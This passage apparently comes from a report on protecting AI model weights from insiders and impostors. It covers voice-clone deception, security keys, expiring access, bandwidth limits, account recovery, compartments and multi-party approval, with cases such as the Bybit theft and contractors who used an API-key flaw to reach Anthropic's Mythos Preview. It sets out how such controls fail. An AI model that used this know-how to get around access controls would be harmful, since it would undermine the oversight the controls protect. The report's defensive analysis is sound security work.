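Most of the listeners in these studies did not know the speakers personally, so staff at a small AI team, who know each other's voices, may think the results don't apply to them. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people remember the voices of friends and partners well, and that a clone good enough to fool a stranger may not fool someone who knows the speaker.

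The few tests with familiar voices only partly support this. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people who knew the speaker often noticed both the likeness and the differences, but they were judging an animated character and had no reason to hurry. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and correctly recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases. It also cites several studies in which a background in computing gave no advantage, so engineers may do no better.

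False alarms are another problem. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a test in which 529 listeners classified 73% of real and fake recordings correctly. Suppose help desk agents identified both real and cloned voices at that rate, and one call in 1,000 came from a clone. They would wrongly suspect about 270 genuine callers for every cloned call, and would still miss 27% of the clones. Agents who wrongly challenged that many colleagues would soon stop acting on their suspicions.

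If a colleague's voice sounds wrong, the listener should hang up and call back. But a familiar voice doesn't prove who is calling, so no rule for resetting an account or approving access to weights should count it as identification.

### Why a security key does not work on a false site

Phishing-resistant authentication removes the need for this kind of judgement. The usual form is a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, though a phone or laptop can store a passkey instead.

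When an employee enrols the device with a site, the device creates two very large, mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key, and links them to the site's web address. The private key stays on the device. The site keeps the public key, which it can use to check the device's signatures but not to produce them.

At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to. The employee touches the device, which signs a message covering both the challenge and the address. The site checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

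If a caller persuades the employee to open a perfect copy of the login page, the attacker can start a login on the genuine site and relay its challenge through the copy. But the browser passes the false address to the device, which has no key pair for that address and so can't sign. The false page can't request the genuine site's key pair either, because the browser lets a page use only key pairs that belong to its own address. Even if the device did produce a signature, it would cover the false address, and the genuine site would reject it.

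Even an employee who believes everything the caller says has nothing to hand over. This protection depends on the site accepting no weaker login method. If it also accepts a code from a phone app, the caller will tell the employee to choose that. A key also doesn't help against malicious software on the laptop, which can wait until the employee has logged in and then copy the session.

### Field evidence for keys

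No one seems to have run a randomised trial of security keys against live attackers, so the evidence comes from companies that adopted them. In 2018, Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. This was Google's own count, and the company announced its own security key that same week.

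In 2019, Google published a broader comparison based on attacks on its users' accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted attacks and prompts on a phone stopped 90%, while nobody who used only security keys fell victim. Codes and prompts probably stop fewer attacks now, because attackers who phone their targets have tools to get past both.

The most useful comparison comes from two real attacks. In the summer of 2022, attackers texted a link to a fake login page to at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare. Three entered their passwords, but the attackers still couldn't log in because Cloudflare required security keys. At about the same time, a very similar attack succeeded at Twilio, a communications company. The two companies differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but at Cloudflare the keys stopped the attack after three employees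 had already been deceived. Rozema and Davis cite 9,931 compromised accounts at more than 130 organisations in the wider campaign.

Ho and colleagues also suggest that spending on hardware authentication, or on password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, may achieve more than spending on training. Even without a randomised trial, the case for hardware keys is stronger than the case for training, because keys work by a known mechanism and have produced consistent results in use.

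### The replacement key

A security key does not stop a caller from persuading the help desk or the engineer to enrol an attacker's key as a replacement.

None of the trials above measured how often help desk agents grant false resets. A company could measure this by randomly assigning agents to one of two recovery procedures and having authorised testers call them. Until someone does, the claim that a call-back or a second approver prevents false resets rests on reasoning and accounts of past breaches. The experiments on collusion and double checking, covered in a later section, give some reason to doubt that a second person will look carefully.

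Developers can at least make requests for replacement keys rarer. If each engineer enrols two keys on the first day and locks one away, an engineer who loses the other does not need to call the help desk. An unexpected request for a replacement then becomes unusual enough to investigate.

### From hospital staff to a few dozen engineers

The people in these studies were hospital and university employees, not engineers who can read model weights. They received standard emails or ones that an expert had spent at most seven minutes on, whereas a state that wants a particular model could spend weeks targeting one person. The click rates therefore probably understate how often people would click in the attacks that matter most, even if engineers are more careful than average.

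The small effect of training matters even less when an attacker can try one engineer after another. If each of 40 engineers has an independent 5% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least one is deceived is 87%. Training that cuts each engineer's risk by a tenth, to 4.5%, lowers that chance only to 84%.

The findings on reporting apply only partly to people with privileged access. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees who used computers frequently for varied work reported 22% of the fake emails, nearly three times the rate of those who used a single specialised program. Engineers might do at least as well. But quick reports protect colleagues only if the attacker contacts several people, and a careful attacker may contact just one.

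The results for security keys should carry over best, because a key works the same way for a nurse as for a research engineer, however alert either of them is. A small team can also close the remaining gap more easily. Replacing every lost key in person would be slow and expensive for a hospital with 20,000 employees, but it is practical for 40 engineers who mostly work in the same few buildings.

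## Least privilege for people who work with model weights

A security key makes it hard for an impostor to get into an engineer's account, but it doesn't limit what an intruder can do once inside. It also doesn't protect against an engineer who takes a bribe. Least privilege helps with both problems by making each account less useful to steal or buy. For model weights, the developer has to work out who needs to read the files, give everyone else another way to do their work, and make the remaining access temporary.

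### Research without reading the files

Most people who work on a model need to use it but don't need the weight files. A researcher testing a new safety filter, for instance, needs the model's answers to a few thousand prompts. The developer can provide a tool that accepts the experiment, runs it on the protected machines that hold the weights, and returns only answers, scores or charts. Fine-tuning can work the same way. The researcher supplies training data, the tool stores a new version of the weights beside the original, and the researcher gets permission to query the new version.

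A non-binding plan from October 2024, still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), includes research tools "without direct access to model weights". Such tools can't cover every task, because an engineer who repairs a damaged file or moves a model to a new data centre has to handle the weights directly. A tool that runs any code a researcher submits is also a weak barrier, because the code could copy the weights into its results. The developer therefore has to restrict what the code can do or how much the tool can return.

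### Access that expires

Engineers who do need the files can start with no access and ask for it each time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which the engineer authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period. A reviewer can then compare the stated reason with the log of what the engineer did.

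Expiry dates matter because people rarely give up access they no longer need. When they change projects, they often keep their old permissions, which can go unnoticed until an attacker finds them.

Making access expire can reduce how long each account can open the weights. A hundred people with standing access hold it for 8,760 hours a year each, or 876,000 person-hours in total. If each of them has access only for the two hours a week they need the files, the total is 10,400 person-hours, about 84 times less. An attacker who takes over an account with expiring access at a random moment would have about a 1.2% chance of being able to open the weights at that moment.

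The reduction depends on keeping grants short. If the system gives everyone an eight-hour session for a two-hour task, the total rises to 41,600 person-hours and the reduction is only 21-fold.

The calculation also understates the risk from attackers who can wait. Someone who controls an engineer's account for a month can wait for the next access grant or request one. A recruited engineer can request access openly and give a true reason. Because all 100 people can still reach the weights, making access expire barely changes Nevo's calculation of how small doubts about individuals add up, unless the number of people who may request access is also cut.

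Anthropic's 2025 standard covered "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights and cannot request temporary access. Anthropic classed anyone who could make such a request as a "sophisticated" insider and excluded them from the standard. It was therefore not claiming that its measures would stop a determined engineer who was entitled to ask for access.

RAND's experts also recommend just-in-time access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to research know-how and puts just-in-time privileged access at the third of five levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. No one seems to have measured whether companies that use just-in-time access lose fewer secrets. The case for it rests on the arithmetic and on breaches in which attackers exploited access that nobody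 needed at the time.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Model weight files are large, which makes them harder to steal even after an attacker reaches them. In May 2025, Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Most of the more than 100 security controls it had added were standard, but Anthropic described this one as more specific to protecting weights and still preliminary.

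A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to leave the network at one gigabit per second, but 9.3 days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic expects eventually to set bandwidth limits so low that an attacker would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of its network. It also reports that staff had to learn what data was leaving and how in order to set the limits, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks in general.

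The extra days help only if someone is monitoring for theft. CISA's testers went unnoticed at a federal agency for five months, and in that time an attacker could move about 16 terabytes at ten megabits per second. The developer also has to allow large legitimate transfers, such as copies of a finished model sent to a cloud partner, and an attacker may try to use the same route. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

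An administrator might also be able to raise the limit. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that Anthropic enforced its limits in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. A stolen administrator login is less likely to be enough to change a hardware limit.

### Account recovery as a privileged act

These restrictions apply to accounts, so anyone who can reset an account's login can get around some of them. Suppose 30 help desk agents can reset any engineer's login at any time. Together they hold that power for 262,800 person-hours a year, about 25 times the 10,400 hours for which the weights themselves are open. A reset lets an impostor request the weights from a trusted engineer's account, though it doesn't open them by itself.

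Resetting a privileged account should therefore follow the same rules as reading the weights. Help desk agents would have no standing permission to do it, a second person would have to approve each reset, and the system would record who did what. The developer also has to decide how to verify that the person asking is the engineer.

| Check | What an impostor would need to do | Cost to the developer |
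|---|---|---|
| Meeting in person | Pass as the engineer in front of a colleague, or carry forged identification | Hours for office staff, possibly days for remote staff |
| Video call | Imitate the engineer's face and voice live | Minutes, if someone who knows the engineer is free |
| Call-back to a known number | Take over the phone or its number, or change the number on file beforehand | Minutes, but useless if the engineer lost the phone too |
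| Manager's confirmation | Deceive or impersonate the manager as well | Minutes, or days if the manager is away |
| Waiting period | Go unnoticed while the company alerts the real engineer | A day or more of restricted work |

A video call can be faked, so it shouldn't be the only check on someone's identity. In February 2024, Hong Kong police said a finance employee had paid out about $25 million after a video conference in which all the other participants were fake. The employer was later identified as the engineering company Arup. Video is more useful if a close colleague asks the questions.

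Call-backs are cheap, and one would probably have stopped the Clorox caller if the complaint is accurate. Criminals can defeat them by persuading a phone company to transfer the victim's number to a new SIM card. They can also try to change the number in the staff directory before calling, so the help desk should not rely on a recently changed number.

A manager's confirmation gives little protection if the help desk accepts it by phone or email, because the attacker can impersonate the manager too. The manager should approve the reset in the company's system, using their own security key. The attacker could still deceive the manager about who is asking, so the manager needs to speak to the engineer first.

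With a waiting period, nobody has to recognise the engineer. The company sends a notice to every device and address it has for them, then waits before restoring privileged access. If an attacker made the request, an engineer who still has a working login will probably object. But a patient attacker will make the request while the engineer is on holiday and may miss the notice.

For people who can read the weights or change oversight controls, a meeting in person is the best default. For an engineer who lives far away, a video call with their manager, a call-back and a two-day wait could replace the meeting. During those two days, the account could be used for ordinary work but not to request privileged access. An impostor could still read the engineer's messages, so the company might want to restrict access to those too.

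Strict key recovery would take very little of a small team's time. If 100 engineers each lost all their keys once every five years, there would be 20 recoveries a year. Even if each took two full days of work, the team would lose 40 of its roughly 22,000 working days a year. The harder case is an emergency at night when the engineer on duty is locked out. The developer should plan for a second engineer to take over rather than make an exception for urgent resets, because an impostor would ask for the same exception.

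### OpenAI's shared code

Developers have found it harder to restrict access to code and documents than to weights. AsiaOne, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, reports that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. Some employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

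OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the main repository does not contain all its code, the critical details of its models, or the weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive research documents, and one of the five people confirmed this. The two accounts are largely compatible, because OpenAI's reply concerns its most sensitive work, while the complaint is about how much else an ordinary engineer could see.

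The sources are anonymous and partly describe past practice, so current practice is uncertain. One of them said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. If this is accurate, the size of the shift suggests that the company had not yet solved the problem.

The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's own coding assistant, if it has broad access, may reveal restricted information to an employee who could not have opened the original file. An internal assistant should therefore be able to read only what the person using it may read. Alfozan allegedly used OpenAI's internal AI tool to look for documents. Prosecutors have not said whether he could have opened them without it.

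### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, which the company had released to only a limited group. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, according to The Next Web and others. Members of a private online group that looked for unreleased AI models had been using Mythos Preview regularly, and proved it with screenshots and a live demonstration.

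According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, using the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

The second account comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A few contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used the key on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

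| | Bloomberg's report, April | Anthropic's account, August |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | An online group, one of whom worked for a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling companies |
| Way in | A contractor's credentials and a guess at the model's location | A flaw that gave them an API key |
| Duration | From the day of the limited release until at least 21 April | About two weeks for Mythos Preview; several weeks for the opening as a whole |
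| Discovery | Not stated | A tip from outside in April |
| Known damage | No evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment | No access to weights, customer data or core networks |

These two accounts probably describe the same event. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, the day of the limited release and exactly two weeks before Bloomberg's story. The month, the model and the involvement of contractors also match, and the outside tip could have been a journalist's request for comment.

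Some details match less well. The August account does not mention an online group, and it describes several contractors where the April reports describe one. Anthropic said it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Bloomberg reported that the group still had access. Bloomberg's information may have been a few hours or days old. Neither account refers to the other, so they may describe two separate incidents.

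In either case, the outsiders used the model without taking the weights. A bandwidth limit would not have helped, because they needed only the model's answers. Least privilege would have helped, because each contractor's key would have worked only for the models assigned to that person. A stolen key would then not have opened Mythos Preview, even for someone who had guessed its location.

Anthropic's security standard already required outside partners to have role-based access and insider-threat protections. However, according to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through contractors' platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, with the filters for biological weapons switched off. Outside companies had vetted these people, and many of those companies could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that worried Anthropic. A developer that counts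 only the people who can read its weights would miss all of these users.

### Why know-how is harder to confine

Engineers also know things that would help a competitor build its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They can be extremely valuable because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. In language models, that requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 as algorithms improved.

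A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, as RAND's 2024 study requires from SL2, but it can't confine ideas the same way. An idea may exist in code, on a laptop, in a chat message, on a slide and in several people's memories at once. Some of the most important ideas are also short. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as influential as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models are built, could leak through an overheard phone call.

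Expiring access and limits on outbound bandwidth, the two main protections for weights, do much less to protect design documents and methods. An engineer who reads a design document for two hours still understands it after the access expires. A one-megabyte document leaves the network in under a second at ten megabits per second, and an engineer who remembers the method doesn't need to send anything.

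Anyone with suitable machines can use stolen weights immediately. Using a stolen training method requires computing power, data and skilled engineers, but the method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Training methods are therefore more attractive to a well-funded competitor or state than to an ordinary criminal, although a criminal could sell them to either.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that developers have to divide the knowledge itself, so that few people know all of it. At their second level, teams informally limit sensitive research to those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all the work takes place at approved secure sites.

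These levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts and a review of the literature, not on evidence that compartments have prevented thefts at AI companies. The experts agreed strongly that compartments were necessary and that people were the main risk. They also thought that amateurs could carry out several kinds of leak, including those through former employees and exposed credentials.

### Whether compartments slow research too much

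Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, and compartments make this harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this objection. They expect noticeable constraints from the third level and say the fifth is particularly difficult for AI research. Their experts generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed sharply over whether the protection was worth the expense.

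Commercial pressure affects that decision. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense, according to AsiaOne. This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the complaints about the shared repository. No one seems to have measured how much compartments slow an AI company down, and doing so would be hard because the loss is partly ideas that researchers would have had if they could see more of each other's work.

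The objection is much weaker against expiring access to weights. Suppose 100 engineers each make two requests a week, and each request takes ten minutes of staff time, including the approver's. That adds up to about 33 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let a developer choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth level for its weights and the second for its know-how. That is a sensible starting point for a company that can't accept strict compartments, provided it gives its few most valuable methods more protection.

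Controls that annoy people also create risks. Engineers who wait hours for approval will keep private copies of files, ask for permanent exceptions or borrow a colleague's session. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do in 2025. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how new controls would affect their work before imposing them. Developers could also track how long requests take and how many exceptions are in force, since a rise in either suggests people will start to avoid the system.

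A less obvious drawback of compartments is that they hide a project from colleagues who might notice that it is dangerous or that someone has tampered with its safety tests. A developer can reduce this risk by giving safety and security reviewers access to every compartment. But each reviewer then knows more than almost anyone else in the company, which makes them a more valuable target for deception or recruitment.

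## Multi-party approval and the ways it fails

A reviewer who can see every compartment is a less valuable target if they can't act alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an industry body for leading AI developers, advises requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks, to prevent both malicious acts and careless mistakes. A second person helps only if their check doesn't rely on anything the first person could have faked or got wrong.

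### Requests, quorums and split secrets

In the simplest arrangement, one person asks for access and another approves it. Anyone who controls the software that enforces this rule can get around it.

A quorum requires any k of n keyholders to act. If the rule is three of seven, an attacker has to win over three people, and the company can carry on with four absent. A higher k makes theft harder but also makes the company more likely to lock itself out. Suppose each of seven keyholders is available 90% of the time, independently of the others. At least three will be available 99.98% of the time, but at least five only 97.4% of the time.

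Secret sharing goes further by splitting the secret itself, such as the key that decrypts the weights, so that no one person holds all of it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Each person gets a different point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the points could be (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

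Someone who knew that all the numbers were positive and whole could still rule out some secrets. Real systems prevent this by choosing the slope at random and keeping only the remainder after dividing each share by a prime number. They use very large primes, but with the prime 11, the three shares become 10, 2 and 5. The first person knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits that, each with exactly one slope, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. The first and third people can recover the secret by subtracting their shares. Twice the slope leaves the same remainder as 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6, so the slope is 3 and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. To require three people instead of two, the system uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

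Somebody has to combine the shares to use the secret, and whoever controls the machine at that moment can copy the secret. A model also needs its weights decrypted while it runs. Secret sharing is therefore better suited to backups and master keys than to daily work on a model.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented quorum protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Computers check that the answers are genuine using a chain of cryptographic signatures that starts from a single key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, controls that key. Verisign, an American company, holds the key that signs the everyday records. Every three months, ICANN has to sign Verisign's key with its own at a formal ceremony.

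IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from the part of ICANN that manages the DNS root zone, requires three of seven outside officers to activate the device that holds the root zone's key-signing key. None may belong to ICANN, its subsidiary or Verisign, and enough of them must stay while the device is active. Each officer controls a smartcard credential. All the cards share a PIN that the policy publishes, so the protection comes from locked boxes and witnesses. IANA lets no staff member know the combinations to both the equipment safe and the credentials safe.

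ICANN uses secret sharing to split the key that protects the backups among seven outsiders, any five of whom can restore it. Every year they must prove that they still have their shares. Without that check, ICANN might not learn until a disaster that three shares were missing and the key could not be restored.

CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how participants confirm what they are about to sign. A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign sends a file of keys. At the ceremony, the signing program calculates a fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if the file changes) and displays it as a list of words. A Verisign representative, whose identity and employment the organisers have just verified, reads out the words for the file Verisign sent. Everyone compares them with the words on the screen, which would differ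 if somebody had swapped the file. The administrator waits for a match before telling the program to sign.

ICANN held its most recent ceremony on 12 November 2026 and allowed four and a half hours for it. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, the computer logs and footage from three audit cameras. An AI developer could take that much care with a master encryption key it uses a few times a year, but not with hundreds of requests a week.

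### The nuclear two-person rule

When handling nuclear weapons, the American military has two people watch the whole task instead of approving a description of it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) require at least two authorised people during any such operation, unless a specific rule allows an exception. Commanders must also keep the number of people involved to a minimum.

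The second person must be competent as well as present. The U.S. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires both members of a team to be able to detect a wrong step in the task promptly, and to act at once to stop it. Both must have passed a personnel reliability programme, and two people with only interim certification can't form a team. A guard who controls the entrance can't serve as the second person for someone inside. Where two locks protect an entrance, nobody may know both combinations.

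Air Force staff must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. The Air Force can then learn from these lapses, whereas a company that investigates only thefts learns nothing from the many times someone could have stolen the weights but didn't.

Several people can still miss the same error, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana, believing the missiles carried no warheads. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. Several groups should have checked the missiles, but they skipped the check or assumed somebody else had done it.

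### How much a second approver adds

Suppose each approver accepts 5% of false requests. If two approvers decide independently, both accept a false request with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one time in 400.

Approvers who work together rarely decide independently. They read the same description, trust the same colleague and want to meet the same deadline. Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of accepting a request that should be rejected. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both accept it is 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, which is about 0.026, or one in 38. Once the first approver has accepted, the second accepts more than half the time, so adding the second approver roughly halves the risk. An independent second approver would cut it by a factor of 20.

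The attacker's freedom to choose an approver can matter even more. If one approval is enough and the attacker may try any of ten independent approvers, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If two approvals are required, an attacker who may ask all ten still has an 8.6% chance of getting them. As at a help desk, the first refusal should block the request, and the system should assign the approvers. An attacker who needs approval from two assigned people is back to one chance in 400, if they really are independent.

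Nobody has measured the 5% figure for AI developers. But the comparison suggests that a company with two approvals per request should work on making them independent before it adds a third.

### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several authorised people had to approve the transfer. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea.

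Bybit kept most of its ether, a cryptocurrency, in a "cold" wallet, whose signing keys stay off the internet. Several signers had to approve each transaction with separate hardware devices. They prepared and viewed transactions through a website run by another company, Safe.

According to an investigation by Safe and Mandiant, the attackers began by compromising a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February and taking over the developer's active cloud sessions, which let them avoid multi-factor authentication. On 19 February they altered the code of Safe's website. Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, found that the altered code was written to act only on particular wallets, including Bybit's, so other customers saw nothing unusual.

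Two days later, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer to a wallet they used for daily business. The website showed each signer the expected amount and destination. Ben Zhou, the chief executive and last signer, later said they had all seen the correct address on Safe's genuine website. But the website sent their devices a different instruction, to replace the program controlling the sending wallet with one the attackers controlled. The devices displayed this instruction in a technical form that hardly anyone could interpret by eye. The signers approved it, and the attackers emptied the wallet. About two minutes after the transaction, the attackers restored Safe's original code.

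Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to replace the loss within days, and customers could still withdraw their money. An AI developer could not undo a theft of model weights by obtaining replacements.

No signer had to be dishonest or careless for the theft to succeed. All of them relied on one website, so their mistakes were almost perfectly correlated, and a fourth or fifth signer using it would probably have approved too. They had some reason to know about the danger, because in October 2024 attackers had taken about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, by infecting developers' computers so that the screens displayed one transaction while the devices signed another.

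Approvers therefore need a view of the action that does not come through the requester's software. Verisign's representative provides that view at the root key ceremony. At an AI developer, the server that holds the weights could send the exact pending command to a separate device, which would display the files, destination and expiry time in plain words. The approver would sign that command with their key, and the server would run only the signed command. Suppose a request describes an engineer moving weights to a testing machine, but the command sends them to outside storage. An approver who sees only the request will accept it, but one who also sees the destination on a separate device could stop the transfer if they know what the right destination looks like.

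### Whether two people restrain each other

Bybit's signers were deceived. A recruited insider might instead ask the approver to join in, and experiments suggest that company can make dishonesty easier.

In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found that people lied most when they worked in pairs and both gained from the lie. Two volunteers each rolled a die in private. The first reported a number, and the second saw that report before rolling and reporting another. Both earned money only if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported a match about 82% of the time. The rate was about 55% when one person made both rolls alone, and about 42% when a lie would benefit only the other player.

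*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of such experiments, pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. People lied more when financial incentives were high and when the lie harmed no third party. In repeated games, they lied more if their partners did, and lying increased as the game went on.

These games involve small sums, no real victim and no risk of prison, so the rates are weak evidence of how many engineers would help to steal weights. But some of the same conditions apply to multi-party approval. An approver who shares the requester's bonus or launch date gains from a dishonest approval, much like the second dice player, while one with a different manager and different targets does not. The increase over repeated rounds is also a reason to rotate approvers, so that the same two people don't spend years doing each other favours.

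A scandal in the American nuclear force shows that vetted people can cheat together too. In 2014, an Air Force investigation implicated 92 missile launch officers at one base, about half of those stationed there, in cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about it without reporting it. They had all passed the reliability programme, and their careers depended on near-perfect scores. Nobody alleged that they misused a weapon, but shared pressure had turned colleagues who were supposed to check each other into accomplices. For the root key, IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy* likewise warns that neglecting personnel security would "jeopardize multi-person control".

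### Double checking in hospitals

Medicine offers the most direct evidence on honest second checks, because many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of those three found significantly fewer errors with double checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the rule. Across the studies, nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of the required checks. The review found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors.

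Individual trials hint that a second checker reduces medication errors. In an Australian trial published in 1992, nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one person checked and 2.12 when two did, a reduction of about 29%. In a 2018 simulation, Douglass and colleagues planted two errors for emergency and intensive-care nurses to find. The proportion that caught a wrong vial rose from 54% with a single check to 100% with a double check. The proportion that caught a dose calculated wrongly from the patient's weight rose from 9% to only 33%. These figures are imprecise because the simulation had only 43 teams. A second person seems to help more when the mistake is visible than when finding it requires repeating the work.

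The mixed results may be partly due to how the second nurse checks. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Where a double check was mandatory, nearly all the checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. These checks had no significant association with fewer errors. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer.

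Approval requests are designed to begin with the requester's explanation, which primes the approver. A developer could reduce this effect by first showing the approver the command and asking what it does and whether the engineer's current project needs it, before showing the stated reason. No one seems to have tested this with access requests, and it would add a minute or two to each.

### Which actions need approval at an AI developer

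*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most specific public rule for model weights. The preliminary draft, which builds on NIST's security controls, requires two authorised people to approve critical operations, especially those involving protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one must be a custodian with the highest of five levels of internal clearance. Two such people must also be present at all times in the rooms where staff can reach protected information, and must escort everyone else.

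The draft gives the limits of private vetting as one reason for dual authorisation. A company can't investigate its employees as a government can, so it should avoid relying on any one of them. It leaves developers to choose most of the actions that need approval. One reasonable division would be:

| Action | Who approves | What they check independently |
|---|---|---|
| Read or repair weight files | One person from another team | The command and the files it affects |
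| Move weights to another site | Two people, including a custodian | Destination and size, confirmed with the receiving site |
| Restore or replace a master key | A quorum, such as three of seven, in person | A fingerprint from a separate copy of the request |
| Raise the limit on outbound data | Two people, including one from security | The new limit and when it ends |
| Reset a privileged account | One person who has met the engineer | The engineer's identity |
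| Add an approver or change the rules | Two people outside the affected team | The full list before and after the change |

Changes to monitoring also belong on the list. The last row of the table matters because an insider who can appoint approvers can appoint a friend or a second account of their own. The Bybit thieves did something similar when they got the signers to replace the program that enforced the signatures.

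Anthropic describes its two-party authorisation for access to weights as a practice it adopted from other security-conscious organisations. It had earlier planned to combine multi-party authorisation with mandatory review of code that runs in production. Without that review, an engineer who couldn't open the weights directly might write a program that could. Anthropic has published no figures on how many requests its approvers refuse, so outsiders can't tell how closely they examine requests.

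### Who should approve

A good approver understands the work, does not report to the requester or the requester's manager, and gains nothing from a quick yes. These qualities conflict in a small company, where the people who understand a project best usually work on it. The Air Force requires that both people be able to detect a wrong step. By that standard, an infrastructure engineer from a different project is a better choice than someone from the legal department who is independent but doesn't know the work. For the riskiest actions, a developer can pair someone who knows the system with someone from security who has no stake in the deadline.

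Approval can also fail when the requester outranks the approver. A junior engineer may not feel able to refuse the head of research, so the system should not assign approvers who work under the requester. Approvers also need to be able to refuse without having to convince the requester. Otherwise a persuasive executive, or someone impersonating one, can wear them down.

NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation to reduce collusion, and Thiergart and colleagues include that advice in the draft. Rotation offers limited protection when an engineer can make repeated requests. Suppose a recruited engineer has one accomplice among ten approvers. Assigning approvers at random, rather than letting the engineer choose, reduces the chance of getting the accomplice on any one request to one in ten. But the engineer can make genuine requests for ordinary work and attempt the theft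 only when the accomplice is assigned. The chance of that happening at least once in seven requests is 52%. Requiring two randomly assigned approvers would defeat a single accomplice, and the monitoring team should look at what happens after approval, whoever gave it.

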